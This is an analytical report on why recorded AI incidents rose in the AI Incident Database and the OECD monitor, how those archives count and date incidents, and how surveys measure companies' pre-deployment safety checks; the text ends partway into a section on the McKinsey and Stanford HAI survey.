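# Rising AI incident reports and corporate safety checks: what the evidence shows

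## The two findings and the terms needed to compare them

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm. Examples in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive, include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that caused a market "flash crash" and a facial recognition error that led to the arrest of an innocent person. Few laws oblige companies to disclose such events, so the public record depends mostly on news coverage. The AIID's editors sort that coverage by hand, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to sort it for its own archive, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Surveys and company disclosures provide separate evidence on how organisations check AI systems for faults before putting them to use. People often argue that because incidents are rising and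 few companies run formal safety checks, the lack of checks must be causing the rise.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a yearly statistical survey of AI called the AI Index. A version of both findings appears in its chapter *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026). The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The same chapter in the previous edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025), reported that the 2024 figure was 56.4 per cent higher than the 2023 figure, which works out at 149 incidents for 2023. No year before 2022 had reached 100.

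The other finding is that almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on standard tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, but far fewer publish scores on responsible-AI benchmarks. These benchmarks are standard tests of safety, fairness, truthfulness or security that let outsiders compare models. Stanford HAI calls the reporting of responsible-AI scores "sparse".

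That finding is narrow because it covers only seven models from seven companies, and only what those companies choose to publish in a comparable form. Stanford HAI itself points out that the same companies also test their models internally. The finding does not show whether a hospital tested its transcription software before doctors relied on it, or whether a bank examined its credit model. Evidence on what share of ordinary companies run checks comes mainly from asking the companies themselves.

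### How firm the annual counts are

A year's incident total keeps growing long after the year ends, because editors go on adding older events. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 148 incidents that the AIID had added between May and July 2026, including an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2024) gave 123 incidents for 2023, and a year later the figure was 149. The 2024 total also grew. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025), a newspaper report from July of that year, gave 265 incidents for 2024, yet the 2026 edition of the Index still uses 233.

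This means that the published rises of 56 per cent for 2024 and 55 per cent for 2025 are not comparable, and their similarity is not evidence of steady growth. The 56 per cent compares an early count for 2024 with a count for 2023 that had an extra year of additions, while the 55 per cent compares early counts for both years. With early counts throughout, the rise was 89 per cent in 2024 (from 123 to 233) and 55 per cent in 2025. With the revised total for the earlier year in each comparison, the rise was 56 per cent in 2024 and at most 37 per cent in 2025 (from 265 to 362). Growth slowed on either measure, provided that The National assigned incidents to years as the Index does. A factor of 1.55 is a fair estimate for 2025 because it compares counts taken about equally long after each year, but the true number could easily be somewhat different.

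The OECD's monitor has also recorded a rise in incidents. It reached 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025. The counts differ this much partly because the OECD's monitor gathers reports with software, which is faster than the AIID's editors. The two archives also define incidents differently.

### Incident, hazard and near harm

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as a case where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has directly or indirectly led to actual harm. The OECD counts as harm injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights and of certain legal protections (including labour and intellectual property rights), and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead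 to one of those harms.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident differently, as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, editors can enter an accusation from a lawsuit without deciding whether it is true. The AIID's counterpart to the OECD's "hazard" is the "issue", which covers harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has yet detected. For example, a research paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack is an issue.

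Near harm falls between the two. It occurs when an AI system helps start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stops it. For example, a robot starts moving dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, or a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank employee steps in as the victim is about to send the money. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that is usually not near harm, because the safeguard was built into the system. Near harms can go into the AIID as incidents, but they fit the OECD's definition of a hazard.

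Because of the rule about built-in safeguards, incident counts record the failures of safety checks, while successes have to be inferred from the absence of entries. If a check leads a company to add a safeguard that works, no entry is added to the archive.

Editors also need a test for whether AI contributed enough to the harm. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If a company's AI project leaks staff data through an ordinary fault in its access controls, the leak fails this test and stays out of the database. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody acts on also doesn't count as an incident.

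The AIID distinguishes reports from incidents, though people use "incident reports" loosely for both. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident is the event that one or more reports describe. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the archive held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, or between four and five reports per incident on average. The annual figures of 149, 233 and 362 are counts of incidents, so an event that fifty newspapers cover should still add only one.

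### Who checks, and what a check is

Responsibility for an AI system usually falls to more than one party. The developer is the organisation that builds, trains or supplies the system, and the deployer is whoever puts it to use in a real setting. A shop that adds a chatbot to its website is a deployer, and the company that trained the underlying language model is the developer. Some firms are both. Waymo, for example, builds the driving software for its robotaxis and also runs the taxis. The benchmark finding concerns developers, while a survey of ordinary businesses mostly concerns deployers.

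A deployer doesn't have to be a business. Scams, impersonation and fraud made up the largest group in Atherton's roundup, with 27 of the 148 incidents, though Atherton warns against reading the groups as measures of how often each harm occurs. In these cases the deployer is typically the fraudster, who would not commission a risk assessment. Any check that could have prevented the harm had to be done by the developer or by the platform that carried, for example, a fake video.

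A formal safety check, as the term is used here, is a documented procedure that an organisation carries out before deployment. It can take four forms, which overlap in practice:

- A safety evaluation measures a system's behaviour against a standard fixed in advance. The shop might put 500 typical customer questions to its chatbot and refuse to launch it if more than five answers misstate the refund policy.
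- Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave. Testers would try to talk the same chatbot into promising a free television, or into revealing another customer's address.
- A risk or impact assessment is a written analysis of what could go wrong, whom it could hurt and how to prevent it. A hospital that wants software to rank patients on a waiting list would set down which patients the ranking might wrongly push back, and how staff would notice.
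- An audit is a systematic examination of a system and its records against set criteria. Stanford HAI gives the example of a bank that compares its credit model's approval and error rates across demographic groups, documents what it finds and corrects the bias before deployment.

These take different amounts of work, and a company can do one and skip the others. The shop may have tested its chatbot thoroughly without writing an impact assessment, so it would count as careful in a survey about testing but not in one about impact assessments. Publishing benchmark scores is a separate practice. A developer can spend months red-teaming a model without publishing a comparable score, and a bank has little reason to run a public benchmark on a credit model that only it uses.

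### What goes into a count of incidents

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw incident count mixes at least three things: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. Written as a product, this gives

N = E × h × p

Here N is the number of recorded incidents. E is exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur, measured in units such as conversations, miles driven or decisions made. The harm rate h is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the recording probability p is the chance that a harmful event is entered in the database. If a system makes ten million decisions in a year, one in 100,000 does harm, and one harmful decision in twenty is recorded, then 100 decisions do harm and the database gains five incidents.

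The formula holds by definition, so no data could refute it. Its use is in comparing two years. The growth in N must equal the growth in E times the growth in h times the growth in p, and for 2024 to 2025 the three have to multiply to about 1.55. Many combinations do:

| Change in use (E) | Change in recording probability (p) | Change in harm rate (h) that a 1.55-fold rise then requires |
|---|---|---|
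| None | None | Up 55 per cent |
| Up 55 per cent | None | None |
| Tripled | None | Down to 0.52 of its former level |
| None | Up 55 per cent | None |
| Tripled | Halved | Up about 4 per cent |

AI has become much more dangerous to use in the top row and about twice as safe in the third. Both rows fit the same totals, 233 and 362, so nobody can choose between them without separate evidence on how much AI is used and how incidents are recorded.

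The third row is plausible. Mengesha and colleagues worked through a case in which use tripled. They estimated that people in the United States had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. They also estimated that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations thus rose by two thirds, while the harm rate fell from about 60% to about 33%.

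Over the same two years, the number of individual cases of this kind that the paper found in the AIID rose from two to six. In the formula, exposure tripled and the harm rate fell to 0.56 times its earlier level, so the recording probability, p, must have risen about 1.8-fold for the number of entries to triple. Two and six cases are too few to support a conclusion about recording, and the estimates of use and harm rely on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which the paper extends to every other chatbot. The paper rates its own confidence as medium. But the example shows the three factors moving in different directions while the count rises. It also shows how small p can be. Six entries against 4 million harmful conversations is about one in 700,000, although many of those conversations will have led to no injury that anyone could have reported.

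The formula needs more care when applied to AI as a whole, because "AI use" combines activities with different risks. Suppose people asked chatbots 100 million cooking questions, with one harmful event per 10 million, and 1 million medical questions, with one per 100,000. Each group would produce ten harmful events. If the number of medical questions then doubled, total use would grow by one per cent but the average harm rate would rise by almost half, even though neither kind of answer had become worse. A rising h can therefore mean that people are giving AI riskier work. The recording probability is also an average, since a death is far more likely to reach the news than a loan that an algorithm wrongly refused.

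### Three explanations for the rise

More use raises E, while better reporting raises p. Reuel suggested both explanations for the 2024 rise, saying that AI was spreading and that a public more aware of it was probably reporting more incidents. The two can reinforce each other, since a widely used technology also attracts more journalists. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to separate them with data from outside the database. It divides incident counts by estimates of use and includes Google search trends as a measure of public attention.

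The weaker-controls explanation is a claim about h, the harm rate. It is the only one of the three in which companies' safety checks play a direct part, but showing that few companies run checks is not enough to support it. If the same low share of companies ran checks in 2024 and 2025, the missing checks might help to explain why h is high, but not why it rose. To explain the rise, checking must have become rarer or worse, or AI must have spread into places where missing checks do more damage. A rise in h would not by itself show that controls had weakened, because fraudsters who get better at using AI also raise it, whatever ordinary companies do before deployment.

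## How incident databases are built

Nobody can count the events that an archive has missed, which makes the recording probability p the hardest of the three factors to measure. Mengesha and colleagues split it into six filters, all of which a harmful event has to pass before it becomes an entry:

- Detection: the harm occurs and someone could notice it.
- Attribution: someone recognises that an AI system was behind it.
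- Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

### How the filters multiply

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model, in a country where people don't speak English, that penalises residents of certain postcodes. In their example, no journalist reports the harm, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. A customer refused credit can't see that the lender has refused her neighbours too, so she may not notice anything wrong. If she does, she is more likely to blame her income or the lender's staff than a model. Until the lender deletes its files, anyone who sorted them by postcode could see the pattern, but an employee who found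 it would have good reasons to keep quiet, and no single customer has the money to sue. If a local newspaper did report the story, the people who send reports to the AIID would probably miss it. Even if one of them submitted it, the editors might reject it, because they treat a statistical disparity without identifiable decisions as an issue rather than an incident.

A robotaxi that kills a pedestrian in San Francisco easily passes the same filters. The death is obvious, and the company's name is on the car. The police write a report, a regulator investigates, and English-language reporters cover the crash within hours.

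Each filter's pass rate is the share of events reaching it that get through, and p is the product of the six pass rates. If 1,000 harmful events occur and every filter lets half through, 500 remain after detection, 250 after attribution, 125 after recording, about 63 after disclosure, 31 after capture and 16 after scope, or 1.6 per cent of the original events. If every filter lets 90 per cent through, 531 remain. The pass rate is less than twice as high, but the database has 34 times as many entries. A bias that looks mild at each filter can therefore keep nearly all harms of one kind out of the database while most harms of another kind get in.

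In a hypothetical example, if a few new volunteers raised the share of incidents a database records from 50 to 75 per cent, it would gain 50 per cent more entries even though AI had done no more harm than before. The same arithmetic applies to real changes in that share.

Mengesha and colleagues expect an event to get through the filters most easily if it is sudden, dramatic and new, if AI is clearly responsible, and if the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. It also helps if the industry is regulated or fashionable. They place biased algorithms that end up in court somewhere in the middle, along with terrorism-related incidents, which governments may keep quiet. They consider slow, diffuse harm to poor or remote communities the least likely to get through. These traits tend to occur together, so an event's chances are often similar at several filters.

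### From a news story to an AIID entry

The AIID relies mostly on volunteers to find incidents. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions in the first half of 2026, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors send in articles they come across rather than searching systematically. Some set up keyword alerts, and some use language models and Google Translate to follow news in other languages. An incident that none of them reads about is therefore likely to be missing from the database.

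An editor then decides whether the submission describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions. A case from April 2026, in which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion with AI-generated legal errors, shows how they work:

1. Is there a specific event? The firm filed a particular motion on a particular day. A general complaint that lawyers rely too much on chatbots would fail here.
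2. Can the source identify an AI system? It need not name the model, but it has to establish that AI was involved.
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm? Without it, the motion would probably not have contained these errors.
4. Was there harm or credible near harm? The court and the other parties had to deal with a defective motion. If a colleague had caught the errors in a private draft, there would normally be no incident.
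5. Is the evidence adequate? One source that supports the essential facts is enough.

The third question, known as the but-for test, is fairly easy to pass. The system need not be the main cause, and a failure to act, such as a missed detection, can count. A tool that worked as its maker intended also passes if a fraudster used it to deceive someone.

Minor harm is also enough to satisfy the fourth question. Atherton and McGregor count a court filing that a lawyer later corrected, an unjustified account suspension, or brief damage to someone's reputation. They exclude annoyance and most service outages, however many users complain. A death and a wrongly suspended account can therefore each count as one incident in the yearly total.

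Once an incident has an entry and an ID number, later sources about the same event go into that entry. In one of the guide's examples, a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and a regulator later opens an investigation. The regulator's notice becomes a second report under the same ID. Lawsuits, recalls and apologies normally go the same way, so years of litigation over one death shouldn't raise the incident count.

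The editor also chooses a date, which determines the year the incident counts toward. Atherton and McGregor want the day of the harmful event if it is known. For an ongoing harm they want the day it first occurred, and for a connected series of events they want the date of the first identifiable one. If the sources give none of these, the editor may use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report of the harm, and as a last resort the publication date of the article that established the entry. These substitutes normally fall after the event, so using them shifts some harm from earlier years into later ones, which could make a rise look slightly steeper than it was.

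### One scam or several

An editor's hardest task is often deciding where one incident ends and another begins. This matters a great deal for deepfake scams, in which fraudsters use AI-generated video or audio of a real person, because the same scam can appear in many countries and impersonate a different person in each.

One such case is "Quantum AI", a fake investment platform that fraudsters promote with invented news pages and deepfakes of public figures. Atherton dates the scam to about 2020 and says it is active in many jurisdictions. Under the guide's rules, an editor could treat it in at least three ways. If sources describe one bounded operation with the same actors, tools and objective, the editor can record it as a single incident. If they document separate victims, dates or countries, the editor can record each as an incident. The editor can also do both and link the entries,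 since Atherton and McGregor allow separate entries for a campaign and its parts when each is useful to people searching the archive.

The AIID has done both. Incident 1236 covers the scam as a whole, and Atherton wants to make it a "central node" for the rest. Incident 1207 covers a deepfake of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys, which Atherton counts as part of the same scam. In the following roundup, Atherton listed a January 2024 Facebook advertisement with the face of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest as Incident 1260. A deepfake of the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, became Incident 1549 in the summer of 2026. That makes at least four entries for what may be one operation. The number could have been anywhere from one to dozens, depending on how strict the editor was and how much time and how many local newspapers the editor had.

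Another category, the variant, covers a distinct event that involves the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. It would let editors group repeated failures of one company's driving software, for example. The category helps less with scams, because victims and reporters seldom learn which tool produced a video. When the system is unknown in either event, Atherton and McGregor recommend that editors mark the two incidents only as related.

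The number of entries is also a poor measure of the size of the harm. Deepfake investment advertisements that reportedly cost 5,000 Swedes 500 million kronor form a single entry, as does a scam network that used 15,500 web domains. The AIID has two entries, one per dog, for a scam in Florida in which scammers sent AI-generated pictures of two missing dogs to their owners and demanded money for the vet. Each decision is defensible, since the owners lived in different cities and the scammers struck on different dates, but the dog scam counts twice as much as the Swedish fraud in the yearly total.

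Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create separate entries merely because a campaign has many posts or targets. They clarified this rule in the October 2026 version of the guide, so editors may have handled earlier scam waves differently. If editors now split such waves into separate entries more or less often than before, the yearly count will change even if the number of scams does not.

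### What the editors go looking for

Besides handling submissions, Atherton searches for incidents that the archive has missed. The results show up in the quarterly roundups, which list every new entry:

| Months | New entries | Older or neglected material in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | The Quantum AI scam, which began around 2020 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | Events from as far back as February 2020 |
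| February to April 2026 | 109 | Searches of Balkan and other southeastern European news |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | A search of Kosovo's news, and previously reported robotaxi and chatbot cases |

The last batch is 36 per cent larger than the one before it, but the dates of the events do not indicate a sudden worsening in the early summer of 2026. Of the 148 entries that Atherton listed, only 56 concern events from May, June or July, while 88 concern earlier events and four have no date. In the batch from November to January, 62 of the 108 entries concerned events from those three months, 45 concerned earlier events and one had no date. Between these two quarters, the number of new entries rose by 40 because more of them concerned older or undated events, while the number about events from the same quarter fell by six.

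The size of a batch is a poor guide to how many incidents occurred in the months on its label. Some events from late July came too late for this batch, and later searches will find more, so the summer may not have had fewer incidents.

Kosovo is the clearest example of how an editor's searches can shape the record. It has fewer than two million inhabitants, yet 15 of the 148 entries concern it. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated media around the country's election, looked more closely at the local press, and then searched older coverage for incidents that foreign media had ignored. Most of the resulting entries describe fake videos or images of politicians. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country, at a company or in a period, because they partly reflect what the editor happened to research.

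A search like this improves the archive's coverage of a neglected place, but it makes trends harder to follow, because Kosovo's incidents were presumably also missing from the totals for earlier years until someone looked for them. If Atherton next spends a month searching the Bolivian press, incidents in Bolivia will appear to rise sharply, even if the actual number has not changed.

Such searches are also the main reason totals for past years keep changing. The spring 2026 search that Atherton described raised the totals for 2023 and 2024. It found fake medical endorsements from 2024 in Croatia and Bulgaria, and a reportedly AI-generated or manipulated video from 2023 that used the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. The batch from May to July also raised the total for 2025, with 41 events from that year that the AIID added after Stanford HAI had published its figure of 362. Including them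 would bring Stanford HAI's figure above 400 if it assigns incidents to years by their official dates.

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, a widely used chart of the AIID's totals, carries a warning that the figures for past years may differ from the latest ones. Those figures can also fall, because editors merge entries that turn out to describe the same event and may remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. Judging by the past year, though, additions far outnumber such corrections.

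### How the OECD's monitor sorts the news

The OECD's AIM uses software instead of volunteers and editors. Suppose forty newspapers report that a chatbot advised a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug. The OECD describes how AIM processes such reports.

Event Registry, a company that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, first groups the forty articles into a single "event", a cluster of articles about the same happening. It tags the event with concepts such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". AIM collects about 1,000 AI-related events each day. Most, such as product launches and company results, have nothing to do with harm.

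Two of OpenAI's language models then sort these events. The smaller one, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards events that seem irrelevant. The larger one, GPT-4o, reads the remaining summaries and labels each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Using the cheaper model first saves money, but any event it wrongly discards never reaches GPT-4o.

The same two models then label each article based on its text. The most common label among the articles replaces the label from the summary. For example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm. If no article describes an incident or a hazard, the event is removed.

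Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the entry's title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It draws on three articles from different outlets, which AIM chooses by each outlet's rank in its own country. Finally, AIM checks whether the event is already in the archive. It converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten existing entries whose numbers are most similar, and uses o3-mini to assess whether the new summary belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new entry.

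The whole process runs daily on events that are one to four days old. The OECD does not describe anyone reading the article and deciding whether to include the incident, as an AIID editor would. It also says it does not independently verify the information from the news outlets.

### Whether the rules stayed the same

A change in the sorting method can by itself make the number of recorded incidents rise or fall. The OECD made one large change to AIM's method in November 2024, when it replaced more traditional machine-learning techniques with language models. It says that it is "currently" re-annotating the older entries with the new method, but its description has used the same wording since at least September 2025. Either the work has been going on for more than a year or nobody has updated the page. Until the OECD says that it has finished, differences between AIM's 2023 and 2025 figures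 may be due to the change in sorting method.

The OECD appears to have made another change, which it has not described. Its published method has three labels (incident, hazard and unrelated) and names models that OpenAI released in 2024 and early 2025. But each entry in AIM comes with a machine-written explanation of its label, and since at least July 2026 some explanations in the OECD's archive have referred to two more categories. "Complementary information" covers responses to past incidents and updates on them, and "beneficial use" appears to cover AI that counters a harm without adding a new one. So the instructions to the models have probably changed, and the models may have changed too.

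The extra categories should make the count more accurate, because the software can classify articles about new laws or court dates separately. They would also lower the count relative to earlier months unless the OECD has applied the categories to old entries too, and it has not said whether it has.

### The January peak, duplicates and composite stories

The highest monthly figure that Stanford HAI reported for AIM was 435, in January 2026, or about 14 entries a day. That was about a third above the six-month average of 326 reported by ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication for the legal technology industry. The OECD's description of its method gives two other figures, about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, without explaining the difference.

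January may no longer be the peak. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in AIM in the first half of 2026 (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards). The OECD showed about 17,050 by mid-September and about 18,100 on AIM's front page in early October. That increase over roughly 18 days implies almost 60 new entries a day. Either AIM now detects several times as many events as in January or the OECD has also been adding older ones, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which. The volume of AI news also matters, since the OECD (2026) found that incidents had grown in number but not as a share of all AI-related news events.

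Whatever the right monthly figure is, it is larger than the number of separate events. In early October, the 17 newest entries on AIM's front page, all dated the 3rd or 4th, included two about the same deepfake video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor. Three more concerned a wave of hacking attacks on South Korean financial firms, and two of those mentioned the same leak of data on 146 housing-loan agents. If each group counts as one event, the 17 entries describe 14.

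The OECD says some duplicates arise because AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. If a death makes the news on Monday, leads to a lawsuit in the autumn and features in a magazine article a year later, AIM may record it three times. An AIID editor would normally attach all three articles to one entry. The four-day limit cannot explain the Kapoor entries, which are only a day apart, so the comparison with existing entries must have failed in that case.

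The software also often creates entries for composite stories, which report no new event but describe a general pattern or combine several older cases. A feature on teenagers who confide in chatbots is one example. General warnings get in as well. Four of the 17 October entries were hazards of this kind, including a speech in which the head of the investment company SoftBank called for international cooperation on AI safety. AIM also labelled a North Korean missile test an incident, although its summary mentions no injury or damage and the OECD's definition requires actual harm.

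Composite stories and duplicates can distort a trend. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for their study of chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, almost a tenfold rise. After they removed the composites and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

This is probably close to the worst case. Suicides linked to chatbots lead to long lawsuits and many feature articles, which AIM's four-day limit handles badly, whereas a minor robotaxi crash may disappear from the news within two days. Across AIM as a whole, probably more than one entry in 25 describes a separate case. But incidents on topics that the press keeps returning to will seem to be rising faster than they are, and people are most likely to look up those topics.

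The same search found 12 matches in the AIID for 2025. Six were individual cases, three were safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three were composites, including one based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Under the October 2026 guide, most of these tests and composites would presumably be issues, since Atherton and McGregor normally exclude failures that stay inside testing and aggregate claims without identifiable events.

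### Other archives, and how far they overlap

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an older alternative to AIM. People compile it by hand, as they do the AIID, but it also includes simpler automated systems and disputes in which nobody has established any harm. Stanford HAI's AI Index used AIAAIC's figures in its 2023 edition and switched to the AIID a year later, so the definition changes between the older Index figures and the newer ones. The word "controversies" in the title of Our World in Data's chart probably dates from when the Index used AIAAIC, because the chart's figures now come from the AIID.

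The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AIID's entries by type of risk, cause and severity, so readers can find, for instance, which incidents involved fraud. It adds no incidents of its own, so a rise in its charts doesn't independently confirm a rise in the AIID's. The AIID has described a similar classifier, which sends each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. The first pass summarises the event and sorts the reported harms into fixed categories. The classifier always uses the latest version of the model, so an incident's category could change after an update even if nobody has edited the entry.

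All of these archives depend heavily on the press, so they tend to miss what it doesn't cover. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to contain too many incidents from rich countries, famous companies and English-language news, and too few from inside private organisations or ordinary administration. They add that a country without entries may still have had incidents. AIM is no better at capturing harms that no newspaper covered, but it probably does better on geography, since it ranks outlets within their own countries and doesn't rely on what volunteers can read. Eleven of the 17 October entries came from outside the United States, including from Vietnam, Türkiye and South Korea.

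Measuring how many incidents the archives share would require matching them entry by entry. The closest available evidence is Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot and self-harm cases, which covers only one topic. AIM has about ten times as many entries as the AIID, but after cleaning, the search found four individual cases in AIM over the two years and eight in the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar but not identical, and think it likely that the archives draw on largely the same sources.

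Measuring the overlap would help researchers estimate how many cases both archives miss. Epidemiologists make this kind of estimate with a method called capture-recapture. Suppose one archive lists 60 cases of some harm, another lists 30, and 20 cases appear in both. The second archive then contains a third of the first one's cases. If it also contains a third of all cases, the total is about 90. The two archives together list 70 different cases, so about 20 are missing from both.

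The calculation assumes that the two archives find their cases independently, but the AIID and AIM don't. Both are likely to include a death that makes headlines around the world and to miss one that only a village newspaper reports. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate of the total is too low. It would still leave out harms that never reached the press, like the refused loans in the postcode example.

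## What companies say they do before deploying AI

Surveys of how companies check AI systems before using them give widely different results. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 24 per cent of businesses using or considering AI had security practices for managing its risks. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reported that 64 per cent of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. Both surveys were under way in September 2025, so the difference comes from who was surveyed and how the questions were worded, not from any change in what companies do.

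Most other figures come from firms that sell advice, insurance or testing. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) draws on the accounting and consulting firm's yearly survey of chief executives. Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026) covers a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, and Datacentre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* covers one by Applause, a software-testing company. The consultancy BCG ran its survey with the journal MIT Sloan Management Review. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) presents survey results that also appear in Stanford HAI's AI Index, which presents the survey as a joint project with McKinsey. A consultancy gains when its survey shows a gap that its services could fill. Its figures may still be accurate, but it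 also chose whom to survey.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | Who answered | Question, as the source describes it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, August to December 2025 | Random sample of 2,112 UK businesses | The person most responsible for cyber security | Has security practices or processes to manage risks from using AI | 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI |
| World Economic Forum, August to October 2025 | 804 people in 92 countries | 316 heads of information security, 105 chief executives, other executives, officials, academics and civil society | Has a process to "assess the security of AI tools before deploying them" | 64% (37% a year earlier) |
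| PwC, published April 2026 | Companies worldwide, number not given | Chief executives | Has formalised its approach to AI risk | 51% |
| Gallagher, in Risk & Insurance, published April 2026 | More than 1,200 businesses worldwide | Not specified | Has conducted AI impact assessments | 44% |
| Applause, in Datacentre Solutions, 2025 | More than 4,400 people, including consumers | Software developers and quality testers | Uses red-teaming | 33% |
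| McKinsey and Stanford HAI, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organisations, none in China | People responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment | What effects responsible-AI policies have had, with "have not implemented" as one option | 11% have none (24% a year earlier) |
| BCG, 2025 | 1,221 people in 70 countries | Not specified | Is implementing responsible AI | 85% (25% have a fully mature framework) |

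None of these questions matches the definition of a formal safety check as a documented procedure before deployment. The World Economic Forum's question comes closest because it specifies the timing, but it covers only security. Gallagher's and Applause's questions each cover one form of check, and the rest cover policies and programmes.

### What the random samples show

DSIT's figure deserves the most weight because the polling company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of UK businesses, excluding sole traders and firms with no IT. Ipsos then weighted the answers by business size, sector and region so that the results would represent that population. By contrast, people who volunteer to fill in a consultancy's questionnaire on AI governance probably work for companies that already have some AI governance in place.

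The 24 per cent comes from a question Ipsos put to the 31 per cent of businesses that had adopted AI tools (21 per cent), were adopting them (4 per cent) or were actively considering it (6 per cent). A firm that is only considering AI has little reason to have security practices for it yet, so the share among adopters is probably higher, but it can't be more than about 35 per cent. Twenty-four per cent of 31 per cent is about 7.4 per cent of all businesses, which would be about 35 per cent of adopters even if every one of those businesses had already adopted AI.

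Answers to the question also don't reliably show whether a company tested its AI. A rule that staff must not paste customer records into a chatbot would count as a security practice, even if the company had tested nothing. A shop that had tested its chatbot but never thought about data leaks could truthfully answer no.

Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) draws on a larger official survey, with 9,251 responses from a random sample of 21,105. It has no figure for safety checks, but both it and Gallagher's survey cover staff training, which allows a comparison between a commercial survey and a random sample. In Gallagher's survey, 62 per cent of businesses had given employees AI training, compared with 32 per cent of the businesses that used AI in Statistics Canada's. The Canadian figure was 68 per cent among AI users with 100 or more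 employees and 24 per cent among those with one to four.

Gallagher's respondents therefore resemble Canada's larger firms much more than its typical ones. The comparison is rough, since Gallagher surveyed businesses around the world and may have worded its question differently. But its panel reported about twice as much training as a random sample, so it probably also overstates how common impact assessments are. If it overstates them by the same factor, the 44 per cent would fall to about 23 per cent, close to DSIT's figure.

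Australia's government-backed survey is less representative than either. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), sponsored by the National AI Centre, covers 418 people who make decisions about AI in organisations with at least 20 employees. This leaves out the very small businesses that are the majority in most countries. Even in this group, only 23 per cent had fully implemented human oversight of their AI, and many organisations overestimate their capabilities, according to Fifth Quadrant's press release *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025).

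The previous edition, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), relates more closely to checks before deployment. It reports that 18 per cent of organisations had assessed a vendor's claims about how well its AI model performs. The share was 58 per cent among the organisations Fifth Quadrant rated most advanced and 6 per cent among the least advanced. Most deployers buy their AI instead of building it, so this is one of the most useful checks they can make, but it was one of the least common practices in the index.

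Later Australian results can't show whether that has changed. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* covers nearly 250 organisations that chose to assess themselves with an online tool. These organisations may be unusually careful or worried, and there is no way to tell which.

### The AI Index–McKinsey survey

The joint McKinsey and Stanford HAI survey is the most detailed of the commercial surveys. It received responses from about 500 organisations across industries and regions, but none from China. McKinsey chose respondents who were directly responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment decisions. Stanford HAI labels the two survey rounds 2024 and 2025, while McKinsey labels the same rounds 2025 and 2026.

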